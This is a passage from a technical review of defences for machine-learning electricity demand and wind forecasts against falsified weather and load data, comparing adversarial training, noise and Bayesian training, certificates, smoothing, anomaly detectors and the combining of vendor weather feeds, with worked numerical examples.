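3. Hold those changes fixed and adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the altered examples, with the true outcome still as the right answer.
4. Start again with new changes, because the old ones suited parameters that no longer exist.

Xu and Teng justify the third step with Danskin's theorem, by which they can find how the worst-case error changes with the parameters by calculating the slope at just the worst-case input. This holds only if the second step finds the worst case. For a neural network, gradient methods usually find an input that causes a large error, but not the largest.

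In the earlier three-hour example, ordinary training does not favor three equal weights of 16.7 MW per degree over weights of 60, −40 and 30. Adversarial training with a 4-degree limit favors the equal weights because their worst error is 200 MW instead of 520 MW. The model still responds to a real warm spell but no longer to a zigzag in the temperatures.

Adversarial training can also make a model ignore inputs it needs. Suppose the temperatures in the historical record were typically only 3 degrees above or below normal. A model that ignored temperature would then typically be off by 150 MW, whereas an attacker who could alter the temperature input by up to 4 degrees could add a 200 MW error to the correct model's forecast. Training against that attacker would favour the model that ignores temperature, and in a heat wave 10 degrees above normal its forecast would be 500 MW too low. The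 alterations allowed in training therefore have to be small compared with the real variation in the weather.

### Results for wind forecasts

Heinrich and colleagues retrained both their wind models only on altered examples, limiting the alterations to about 0.5 metres per second, as in their attacks. The table gives the average RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Model and training | No attack | Untargeted attack |
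|---|---|---|
| Germany, ordinary | 5.24% | 46.18% |
| Germany, adversarial | 6.22% | 7.77% |
| Single farms, ordinary | 12.90% | 15.30% |
| Single farms, adversarial | 13.24% | 14.99% |

Retraining removed almost all of the German network's vulnerability to this attack, but increased its error when not under attack by about a fifth. The farm models had little excess sensitivity to remove. Retraining reduced their error under attack by 0.31 percentage points and increased their error when not under attack by 0.34 points.

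Attacks with a more specific aim kept more of their effect on the German network. On the 0-to-1 TARS scale, where 1 means unaffected, its scores rose from almost zero to 0.69–0.79 for the four target shapes, and from 0.10 or less to 0.46–0.67 for the four output bands. Some targeted attacks still succeeded. The farm models' scores, already 0.78 or higher, rose by 0.03 to 0.05.

The figure of 7.77% probably understates the error a skilled attacker could cause in the retrained network. An untargeted attack searches for the largest possible error, so no other attack with the same limit should cause a larger one. Yet the untargeted attack gave a performance score (PRS) of 0.82, while attacks that pushed the forecast into one of the three upper bands gave scores of 0.61 to 0.64, and lower scores mean more damage. A score of 0.82 corresponds roughly to an error 1.2 times the normal one, and 0.61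 to 1.5 times. The untargeted search must have missed worse inputs, perhaps because the network had trained against that same search. Retraining still helped, since even an error 1.5 times the normal one would be only about 9% of capacity.

The network's higher error on normal data may mean that it now responds too weakly to real changes in wind. To test this, one could raise every wind speed by 0.5 metres per second and compare the change in the forecast with the turbines' power curve.

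### Results for demand forecasts

Xu and Teng trained their demand network to withstand missing weather data. They minimised the sum of three errors: the ordinary error, the error when the attacker blocks inputs to raise the forecast, and the error when the attacker blocks inputs to lower it. They could calculate the worst combination of blocked inputs exactly, but this took about half an hour for each pass through the 32,000 examples. Running the calculations in parallel cut the time to 1.7 minutes.

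Without an attack, the network's MAPE rose from 6.07% to 6.95% when the operator replaced missing values with zeros during training, and to 6.88% with averages. But the typical shift in the forecast under attack generally fell by more than half. Xu and Teng measured this shift from the network's unattacked forecast, so it is not a MAPE under attack and can't be compared directly with the 6.95%.

Replacement with zeros was more harmful than replacement with averages, and the network trained with zeros also resisted attacks with averages better than the network trained with averages did. Training against one attack can therefore also protect against a weaker attack of the same kind. Xu and Teng did not test whether it protects against false values.

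Tang and colleagues used a simpler method on their network for the next day's average load. They generated the false training data once, before training began, from fixed patterns instead of searching for the most harmful changes. They capped the acceptable MAPE without an attack at 10% and chose one setting for each pattern:

| Pattern in the false training data | MAPE without an attack |
|---|---|
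| None (ordinary training) | 7.6% |
| The two latest hourly readings doubled | 9.8% |
| A ramp over the latest 12 hours, peaking at 20% | 9.8% |
| A random tenth of the readings raised by 80% | 9.7% |

All three retrained networks did better than the ordinary one under strong attacks and slightly worse under weak ones. Each also resisted the two patterns missing from its training data about as well as the other two networks did. In an earlier conference version, Tang and colleagues drew the size of the false changes at random from a range so that one network would learn from attacks of different strengths.

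This is some evidence that protection can carry over from one crude attack to another. But the readings in these comparisons were always falsely high, whereas falsely low readings are more likely to leave a grid short of power. Tang and colleagues also did not test the networks against optimised changes. Settings that reduced accuracy more gave more protection against strong attacks, but one of them raised the MAPE in normal use to 20.7%, which would make the forecasts unusable for scheduling power plants.

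Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, report an improvement at almost no cost. Their LSTM forecast one household's average power for the next day, on a scale where the data run from 0 to 1. They added altered copies of the data, at five attack strengths, to the training set. At the largest strength, 0.25, the results were:

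| Attack | RMSE under attack, before → after | RMSE without an attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 0.375 → 0.093 | 0.076 → 0.076 |
| Many gradient steps | 0.458 → 0.107 | 0.076 → 0.080 |

Krishan and colleagues describe designing the false inputs for the original network and then measuring the retrained network's error on them. An attacker with full access to the retrained network would design new inputs for it, so the errors of 0.093 and 0.107 may understate what such an attacker could cause. Changing the inputs by a quarter of their range is also conspicuous.

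An attacker can also mislead one forecast by altering other series. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, studied forecasters that use many related series together, as an operator might use the loads of several zones. As a defence, they trained a second model to act as the attacker. It learned which few series to alter and by how much, and kept adjusting as the forecaster improved. This defence outperformed the simpler ones they compared it with. It covers more attacks than training on a fixed pattern of changes does, but the forecaster still learns only from the changes that the second model finds.

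### Bayesian training and training on noise

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over many sets of parameters that fit the data, rather than a single set, and averages their forecasts. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Load Forecasting towards Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Learning*, prove that their version can make load forecasts more robust to attackers with various aims without making them less accurate. The exact method takes a lot of computing, so they also developed a faster approximation. In their experiments, it was more robust than four recent robust forecasting methods and maintained its accuracy when there was no attack.

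Averaging could achieve this by cancelling excess sensitivity, which tends to differ between models. Suppose three models of the three-hour example have these weights:

- 60, −40 and 30
- −40, 60 and 30
- 30, 30 and −10

Each model's weights add up to 50 MW per degree, so all three respond correctly to uniform warming. An attacker limited to 4 degrees can shift their forecasts by 520, 520 and 280 MW, but can shift the average of the three by only 200 MW, because its weights are all equal at 16.7 MW per degree. The differences between real networks would not cancel so neatly, especially if the networks had all learned the same harmful pattern from the data.

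Adding random noise to the training data takes even less computation. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, tested this on DeepAR, a network that forecasts a range of outcomes from past values. Their four datasets included electricity use, exchange rates and road traffic. Networks trained on noisy data tended to do much better than ordinary ones at every attack strength, and also tended to be more accurate without an attack.

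The linear example suggests why. Random errors of 4 degrees in each temperature would typically change the forecast by 312 MW in the model with weights of 60, −40 and 30, but by only 115 MW in the model with equal weights. Training on noise therefore favours equal weights. It would probably help less with the German weather maps, because random noise at the attack's limit hardly affected that network's error, so training on such noise would change the network little.

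### Passing intervals through a network

All of these results show how a model performed against the attacks tried, while a certificate covers every change within the limit, including changes nobody has thought of.

The simplest way to calculate one is to give each input a range and work out the range of the result. Suppose a forecast is 8,000 MW plus the output of one unit, which computes

a = 60x₁ − 40x₂ + 30x₃

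and outputs a if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the number of degrees by which the temperatures at three hours exceed 25. All three are 5, so a is 250 and the forecast is 8,250 MW. An attacker can change each temperature by up to 4 degrees, so each x lies between 1 and 9.

The lowest possible value of a combines the lowest inputs where the weight is positive with the highest input where it is negative:

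60 × 1 − 40 × 9 + 30 × 1 = −270

The highest value reverses these choices:

60 × 9 − 40 × 1 + 30 × 9 = 770

The unit replaces negative values with zero, so its output lies between 0 and 770. The certificate guarantees that no permitted attack can move the forecast outside the range from 8,000 to 8,770 MW.

In a deeper network, the output ranges of one layer become the input ranges of the next. The computed range always contains the true one but is often much too wide, because the method treats the units as if they varied independently. Suppose two units both output x₁, which lies between 1 and 9, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 1 − 9 = −8 to 9 − 1 = 8. This excess width can build up from layer to layer.

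Another method calculates an upper bound on the whole network's sensitivity by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can magnify a change. If the first layer can at most triple a change in temperature, the second can at most double it, and the last converts each unit of change into at most 50 MW, the forecast can move by at most 3 × 2 × 50 = 300 MW per degree. The true limit is usually lower, because no single change gets the largest response from every layer. Yoon and colleagues note that defences that control this sensitivity during training have worked only for moderately sized networks.

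### Smoothing a numerical forecast

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of a network's layers. It adds random noise to the inputs many times and averages the forecasts:

g(x) = average of f(x + e), where e is noise with standard deviation σ in each input

Most work on smoothing concerns classifiers. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive guarantees for numerical outputs. If s is the standard deviation of the forecasts under the noise, an attack of size R can move the smoothed forecast by at most

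s × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)

Here R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the linear model with weights of 60, −40 and 30, noise of 4 degrees gives an s of 312 MW. An attack of size 4 can then move the forecast by at most 410 MW according to the formula, although the true maximum is 312. Zhang and Frank get a tighter limit by also using G, the steepest slope of the smoothed forecast:

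√(s² − σ²G²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R × G

In a linear model, s equals σG, so the first part is zero and the limit is exactly 4 × 78 = 312 MW. In practice, a program must estimate s and G from a finite number of noisy forecasts, so the guarantee has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. Zhang and Frank tested the method on predicting how far a picture of a handwritten digit had been rotated, not on energy data.

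Yoon and colleagues prove a related result for forecasts that give a range of outcomes. If such a forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation s, its average shift per unit of a very small attack is at most s/σ, or 78 MW per degree in the example. In their tests, smoothing usually helped against moderate and large attacks but sometimes made forecasts slightly worse under small ones.

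Smoothing by itself leaves a linear model unchanged, because positive and negative noise cancel on average. It can certify how sensitive the model is, but it does not remove excess sensitivity. Smoothing also introduces an error where the slope of demand against temperature changes. If demand is flat below 20 degrees and rises by 50 MW per degree above it, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 degrees makes the smoothed forecast at 20 degrees about 80 MW too high.

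A bigger problem for weather maps is that R grows with the number of inputs. Changing all 42,500 wind speeds behind one hour of the German forecast by 0.5 metres per second gives an R of about 103 metres per second. Wind output has a known range, from zero to full capacity, and *Fortifying Time Series* (2026), a study of certified anomaly detection, describes bounds for smoothed functions with a known range. If a 50-gigawatt fleet has a smoothed forecast of 30% of capacity and the noise's standard deviation, σ, equals R, the guaranteed range runs from about 6% to 68% of capacity, a width of 31 gigawatts. A guarantee this wide is nearly useless, and it would still require noise with a standard deviation of 103 metres per second at every grid point, which would hide the weather pattern.

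### Certificates for real forecasting models

Nobody appears to have published a certificate in megawatts for a model fitted to real load, wind or solar data. Xu and Teng came closest, by passing intervals through the layers of their demand network and using the results to set up an exact search for the highest and lowest forecasts an attacker could cause. When the search finds a proven optimum, that optimum is a certificate for the given hour and limit on the attack. They used the search to measure attacks on real metropolitan load data, but reported the shifts as percentages, not as guaranteed ranges in megawatts. Their network was small, and the method might be too slow for a network that takes weather maps as input.

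Researchers have verified other neural networks used on power grids. *Analytical Verification of Performance of Deep Neural Network Based Time-Synchronized Distribution System State Estimation* (2023) calculates the largest error that measurement errors within a permitted range can cause in a network that estimates the current state of a local grid. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) examines networks that classify generation schedules as secure or insecure. A 1% input change could alter the classification in 1.3% of test cases before retraining on the harmful examples the study had found, and in 0.7% afterwards. These results suggest that existing methods could certify small demand models.

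Some guarantees cover only random errors. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on a network's mean squared error when its inputs contain random noise. The measure is quick to compute and could help when sensors are faulty. The bound would not cover changes chosen by an attacker, like those that misled the German wind network.

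A tight certified bound on changes in the forecast can be a sign of a bad model. On a very hot day, a real warming of 4 degrees Fahrenheit across PJM's region could add some 10,000 MW of load. A model certified to change its forecast by no more than 2,000 MW for any 4-degree change would badly underestimate demand in a real heat wave. For a model that works properly, the bound must be at least as large as the legitimate response, which may already exceed the operator's reserve. The certificate can therefore show only that the model has little sensitivity beyond that response.

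### Whether the protection is worth its cost

An operator pays for adversarial training with less accurate forecasts every day, while attacks may be rare or never happen. Heinrich and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how common attacks would have to be. For the German network, retraining adds 0.98 percentage points of error to each ordinary forecast and removes 38.41 points from each attacked one. If the harm is proportional to the RMSE, retraining pays off when attackers falsify more than

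0.98 / (0.98 + 38.41) = 2.5% of forecasts

or about nine days a year. If the harm grows with the square of the error, two days are enough. For the farm models, attackers would have to falsify about half of all forecasts. On a 50-gigawatt fleet, the everyday cost of retraining the German network is an extra 490 MW of typical error.

These thresholds are probably too low, because they are based on an attacker who knows the network's parameters and an operator who acts on forecasts that are off by almost half of capacity. No attack on a grid forecast is publicly known, so an operator would also struggle to justify even two days a year from experience.

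Tang and colleagues suggest using the retrained model only when a separate check raises an alarm, which would avoid most of the model's drawbacks in normal operation. This works only if the check detects the attack, and it is most likely to miss small, plausible changes.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary forecasts may also be avoidable. Training on noise and Bayesian training both reportedly improved robustness without it, which is plausible if they mainly remove sensitivity that never helped the forecast. Trying both methods on the German weather maps, against attacks designed anew for each trained model, would be a much harder test than most so far.

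## Tests of input checks and of combining weather sources and forecasts

An operator can also protect a forecast without retraining the model, either by screening the incoming data and repairing suspicious values or by combining several weather sources and forecasts so that one false source has less influence. Either method would suit a company that rents its forecasting model and cannot retrain it.

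### What a simple screen can catch

The simplest screens use a station's own history to set a normal range for the hour and season and a limit on how fast a reading can change. Screens can also compare a reading with an estimate from neighbouring stations, and reject physically impossible combinations, such as a dew point above the air temperature.

Suppose an operator estimates a station's temperature from neighbouring stations with a standard error of 1.5 degrees, and flags any reading more than 4.5 degrees from the estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, about 0.27% of unaltered readings will trigger a false alarm, which is about three a day for a network of 49 stations reporting hourly, like ERCOT's. A reading that is 4 degrees too high would trigger an alarm only about 37% of the time. But if the station stayed 4 degrees too high all day, its average gap from the estimates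 would reveal the bias, because ordinary errors partly cancel over 24 hours.

A forecast of tomorrow's temperature is harder to check because nobody has measured that temperature yet. The operator can only compare the forecast with earlier forecasts, other suppliers' forecasts and normal temperatures for the season.

### Long runs of false load readings

In a run of false load readings, the middle values can look normal because their neighbors are false in the same way. *Descriptive Analytics-Based Anomaly Detection for Cybersecure Load Forecasting* (Yue, Hong and Wang, 2019) presents a method for detecting such runs. Suppose load is steady at 1,000 MW and an attacker changes six consecutive hourly readings to 1,100 MW. The first and last stand out because they are next to true values. The program replaces them with forecasts of about 1,000 MW, so the second and fifth readings become the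 new edges. It repeats the search until it finds no more anomalies.

*Assess the Impact and Evaluate the Response to Cybersecurity Issues (AIERCI)* (Yue, 2018) gives results from simulations with 500 samples. The table covers one of the method's two settings. The size of the change is apparently a share of the load, and the last column gives the MAPE after repair.

| Size of change | False readings missed by a single search | Missed by the repeated search | False alarms, repeated search | MAPE after repair |
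|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 2.1% | 1.84% |
| 10–20% | 42.5% | 30.8% | 3.0% | 2.14% |
| 20–30% | 27.4% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 2.00% |
| 30–40% | 19.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.94% |
| 40–50% | 15.7% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 1.86% |

Repeating the search helps a lot against large changes and very little against small ones. The error after repair was highest for changes of 10–20%, which are large enough to matter but often missed by the method. The other setting had fewer false alarms (1.3% to 2.0%), and its error also peaked in this range, at 2.51%.

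At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the method would flag about 180 unaltered readings a year in a single hourly series. If an attacker falsified 24 readings that year by less than 10%, the method would flag about nine of them, and someone would have to distinguish those nine from the false alarms.

*Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection for Load Forecasting Under Cyberattacks* describes a method that first classifies an attack as one of several known patterns, then estimates when it occurred and how strong it was. The method reportedly detected attacks with relatively high accuracy in thousands of simulated scenarios. It may do worse on an unfamiliar pattern because it is built around known ones.

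### Checking temperatures against demand

Many power companies buy weather data that a vendor has already checked. Sobhani, Hong and Martin (2020), in *Temperature anomaly detection for electric load forecasting*, warn that such data may still have many defects, although many forecasters trust it completely.

An earlier thesis, *A Load-Based Temperature Prediction Model for Anomaly Detection* (Sobhani, 2017), reversed the usual demand model by estimating temperature from demand. High demand can mean either hot or cold weather, so Sobhani fitted separate equations above and below 61°F. The model also used the calendar and demand in the three hours before and after. Its estimates were off by an average of 2.4°F. The method flags a temperature if it differs from the estimate by more than the average difference plus one standard deviation.

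To test the method, Sobhani took two years of temperatures from the GEFCom2014 competition and raised a random share of them by a fixed percentage. The table gives the share of false temperatures that the method missed.

| Increase in temperature | 10% of readings falsified | 40% of readings falsified |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 83% |
| 10% | 41% | 57% |
| 20% | 14% | 36% |
| 40% | 4% | 28% |

The method never flagged more than about 6% of the true readings, but it missed at least four-fifths of the readings that had been raised by 5%. On an 80°F day, a 5% increase is 4°F, the limit in the main Swiss attack. The method did worse when more readings were false, probably because the false readings raised the average and spread that set its threshold.

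Removing the flagged readings improved the demand forecast in all 32 combinations that Sobhani tried. It cut the MAPE from 10.63% to 8.24% when 40% of temperatures had been raised by 40%, but only from 6.07% to 6.06% when 10% had been raised by 5%.

He also ran the method on unaltered data from New England, pairing eight load zones with seven weather stations. The method flagged some real faults, including temperatures that stayed exactly the same for hours. But removing the flagged readings improved the forecast for only 32 of the 56 pairs, not much better than chance.

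The method needs to know the load at the time of each temperature reading and for three hours afterwards, so it can clean a historical record but can't check tomorrow's weather forecast. It offers some protection against poisoning, but none against tampering with the weather forecast, which is the attack that most studies simulate. *Exploring Physical-Based Constraints in Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2022) adds that this method would be less likely to catch an attacker who also uses AI.

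### Comparing forecasts from shortened inputs

Ma and colleagues' detector, from December 2025, relies on the fact that time-series foundation models accept inputs of any length. An attacker designs false data for one complete input, and the changes may not work as intended if some of the readings are missing. The detector works as follows:

1. Split the past readings into shorter series, for example the odd-numbered and the even-numbered hours.
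2. Forecast from each shorter series.
3. Measure how closely the forecasts agree, using their correlation.
4. Raise an alarm if the agreement is lower than for almost all of a set of clean inputs.

The detector needs no examples of attacks and no access to the model's parameters. The table gives its error rates on real demand data when the attacker could only query the model. The ranges for TimeGPT cover three ways of shortening the input.

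| Forecasting model | Northern Illinois: false alarms | Northern Illinois: attacks missed | Romania: false alarms | Romania: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0.7–5.2% | 0.7–4.5% | 0% | 3.7–7.3% |
| TimeLLM | 3.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| TimesFM | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are much better than those of the older methods, but each comes from only about 80 to 130 clean inputs and a similar number of attacked ones. Finding no errors in 100 cases is consistent with a true error rate of 3%. A 4% false-alarm rate would mean about one false alarm a day for a company that forecasts every hour.

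Ma and colleagues examined some of the attacks that the detector missed and found that about 30% had not made the forecast worse. Others had done substantial damage, including one on the Illinois data that tripled the forecast's error.

### Detecting and repairing the input

A detector that only raises an alarm leaves the operator without a forecast, so *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the 2025 study, added a repair step. Six small models each assess a different kind of evidence, such as the shape of the forecast or how well the forecaster predicts the later part of its input from the earlier part. A seventh model combines their outputs and accepts or rejects the input.

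The study reports detection as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best version scored between 0.92 and 1.00 across all six combinations of dataset and attack. Other versions scored as low as 0.78, which is a modest result because a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0.67 when half the inputs are attacked, as in the study's household and business data. The anomaly detector built into TimeGPT never scored above 0.32.

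F1 also depends on how common attacks are. In one comparison, the best version caught 96.2% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.2% of clean inputs. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were attacked, it would catch about 96 of them and raise about 218 false alarms. Fewer than a third of its alarms would be real, and its F1 would be about 0.46.

Shi and colleagues trained the seven models together by reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions. This complicated training seems to have added little, since the resulting version scored 0.965 in the same comparison and an ordinary neural network trained on labelled examples scored 0.951.

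To repair a rejected input, the program separates it into a slow trend and four levels of finer detail, then shrinks the detail. It decides how much to shrink by finding a similar stretch in the same customer's or region's clean history. The study measures distortion as

Σ (clean − altered)² / Σ (clean − average)²

where the average is that of the clean readings. Repair reduced this measure by between 35% and 83%. The measure squares each difference, so the largest cut, from 11.5 to 1.9, reduced the typical distance from the true readings by about 59%.

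An operator who replaced every reading with the clean average would score 1. On the regional demand data, the repaired inputs scored between 1.6 and 1.9, so by this measure they were further from the true values than the clean average was. A few unusual inputs may have inflated these average scores. But the attacked inputs scored between 2.4 and 11.5, which suggests that many of the changes were large enough for a much simpler check to catch.

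Repair helped some forecasts much more than others. On the Illinois data, under the query-based attack, it reduced the squared difference from the unattacked forecasts by about 50% for TimeLLM but only about 10% for TimesFM.

The repair program also worked least well in unusual conditions. It cut distortion by 62% when similar history from the same season was available, but by 29% during rare events. In those events it found a close enough match to attempt a repair in only 55% of cases. In the rest it used a forecast that carries recent demand forward, which would be a poor guide in conditions like those on the first morning of Winter Storm Elliott.

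### Whether either system faced an attacker who adapts

Neither study tested an attack designed to defeat its own detector. Ma and colleagues' section on adaptive attacks uses an existing attack that alters 40% of the readings. Their detector missed 1.0% of these attacks and 1.9% of the ordinary ones. They also argue that an attacker cannot predict which shortened inputs the operator will choose. That is a reasonable argument for some protection, but the operator chooses only once, and nobody tested what happens if an attacker learns or guesses the choice.

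Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how their defence works but not its exact settings. However, they tested it against two existing methods, one of which other researchers developed to generate realistic anomalies rather than to attack forecasts. They also appear to have trained the detector on examples from the same two methods, so its scores may not hold for others.

Research on weather models shows that detection rates can depend heavily on the attack. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* describes a test that looks for extra variation in the data, on the generous assumption that the defender knows the natural variation exactly. The test caught two older attacks more than 95% of the time, except when one of them targeted temperature, where it caught 46%. Although the study's own attack was not designed to evade the test, it needed smaller changes, and the test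 caught it only about 3% of the time for wind and temperature and 0.2% of the time for rain.

### One false feed out of three

An operator with several weather feeds can combine them by taking the mean or the median (the middle value). Suppose the true temperature will be 80 degrees and two vendors forecast exactly that, but the third feed is 6 degrees too high:

- The mean of 80, 80 and 86 is 82, which is 2 degrees too high.
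- The median is 80, so the false feed has no effect.

Honest vendors rarely agree exactly, so one false feed can still shift the median. If two honest vendors forecast 79 and 81 degrees and the false feed reports 100, the median is 81. The false feed cannot push the median above the higher honest forecast. If two of the three feeds are false, the median gives no protection.

The median is somewhat less accurate than the mean on ordinary days. If each vendor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the standard deviation of the error is about 1.15 degrees for the mean of three vendors and 1.34 for the median. Real vendors tend to make similar errors, so the difference should be smaller.

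PJM's weighted average gives more influence to vendors with a good record. If one of them had half the weight, a 6-degree error in its feed would move the average by 3 degrees. That vendor's weight would fall only after the errors had shown up in its record.

### When the sources share an error

Weather vendors are less independent than they look. The Weather Company's *WSI Trader Load Forecast* describes a vendor's forecast as a weighted blend of all available weather models, including the European and American global models and the company's own, with the first few hours adjusted to match the latest observations. ISO New England's *ISO-NE weather forecast improvements aid grid operations* (2023) describes new data that the operator gets from outside vendors but that is based on National Weather Service stations.

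Suppose three vendors each give half their weight to the same global model, and that model's temperature forecast is 6 degrees too high. All three vendors' forecasts are then 3 degrees too high, and so are their mean and median. Under ISO New England's written procedure, the forecaster checks whether the vendors' forecasts converge or diverge. Here they would converge, so the check would wrongly reassure the forecaster.

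Comparing an AI weather model with a conventional one has similar limits. "Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting" considers doing this whenever the AI model predicts extreme weather, but an attack that hid a real storm would never trigger the comparison. A disagreement would not prove an attack, since AI models sometimes predict extremes earlier and more accurately than conventional ones. And if both models start from the same false observations, they may agree on the wrong forecast.

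### Combining demand forecasts

An operator can also run several demand models and combine their results. Suppose false temperatures designed for one model raise its forecast by 900 MW and the forecasts of two others by 300 MW each. The mean rises by 500 MW and the median by 300 MW. If all three models have the same weakness, the mean and median both rise by 900 MW.

Forecasting models could realistically share a weakness, since the false temperatures that Chen and colleagues designed on a substitute network also misled the real one. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a study of image classifiers, notes that an attack which transfers well between members of an ensemble will probably fool the whole ensemble. It also reports that reducing this transfer was not enough by itself to make the ensemble robust.

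Combining models also cannot remove the error that arises when a model responds correctly to false weather. In the earlier three-hour example, every good model raises its forecast by 200 MW when all three temperatures are 4 degrees too high. Averaging three weather feeds, one of them false, reduces this error too. The worst case falls from 520 to 173 MW for the badly fitted model and from 200 to 67 MW for the model with equal weights. An operator that buys complete demand forecasts from several vendors, as MISO does, may get the benefits of combining both models and weather feeds if the vendors use different weather data.

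### What operators use and what they have measured

PJM, ISO New England and ERCOT combine several vendors' weather forecasts. Altalo and Smith (2004) describe an early case in California, where the operator could give its vendors different weights in different regions. NYISO refers to a single weather vendor in an undated description of its day-ahead forecast.

The stated reason for combining sources is accuracy. Altalo and Smith report that weather errors can cause 40% to 90% of the error in a demand forecast, which is enough reason to buy a second weather forecast. EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative*, from a research institute funded largely by utilities, compared forecast providers and found large differences in their accuracy. ISO New England expected a better load forecast from adding 15 weather stations to its eight. If the stations are weighted equally, the change would also reduce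 the effect of a 5-degree error at one station on the average temperature from 0.6 to 0.2 degrees, though the operator did not give this as a reason.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well an operator's combination of weather feeds withstands deliberate falsification. The accuracy gained by combining feeds is a poor guide to this. If three vendors all repackage the same global model, combining their feeds hardly improves the forecast, but taking the median would still exclude a false value inserted into one vendor's feed. The median would not protect against a false value in the shared model.
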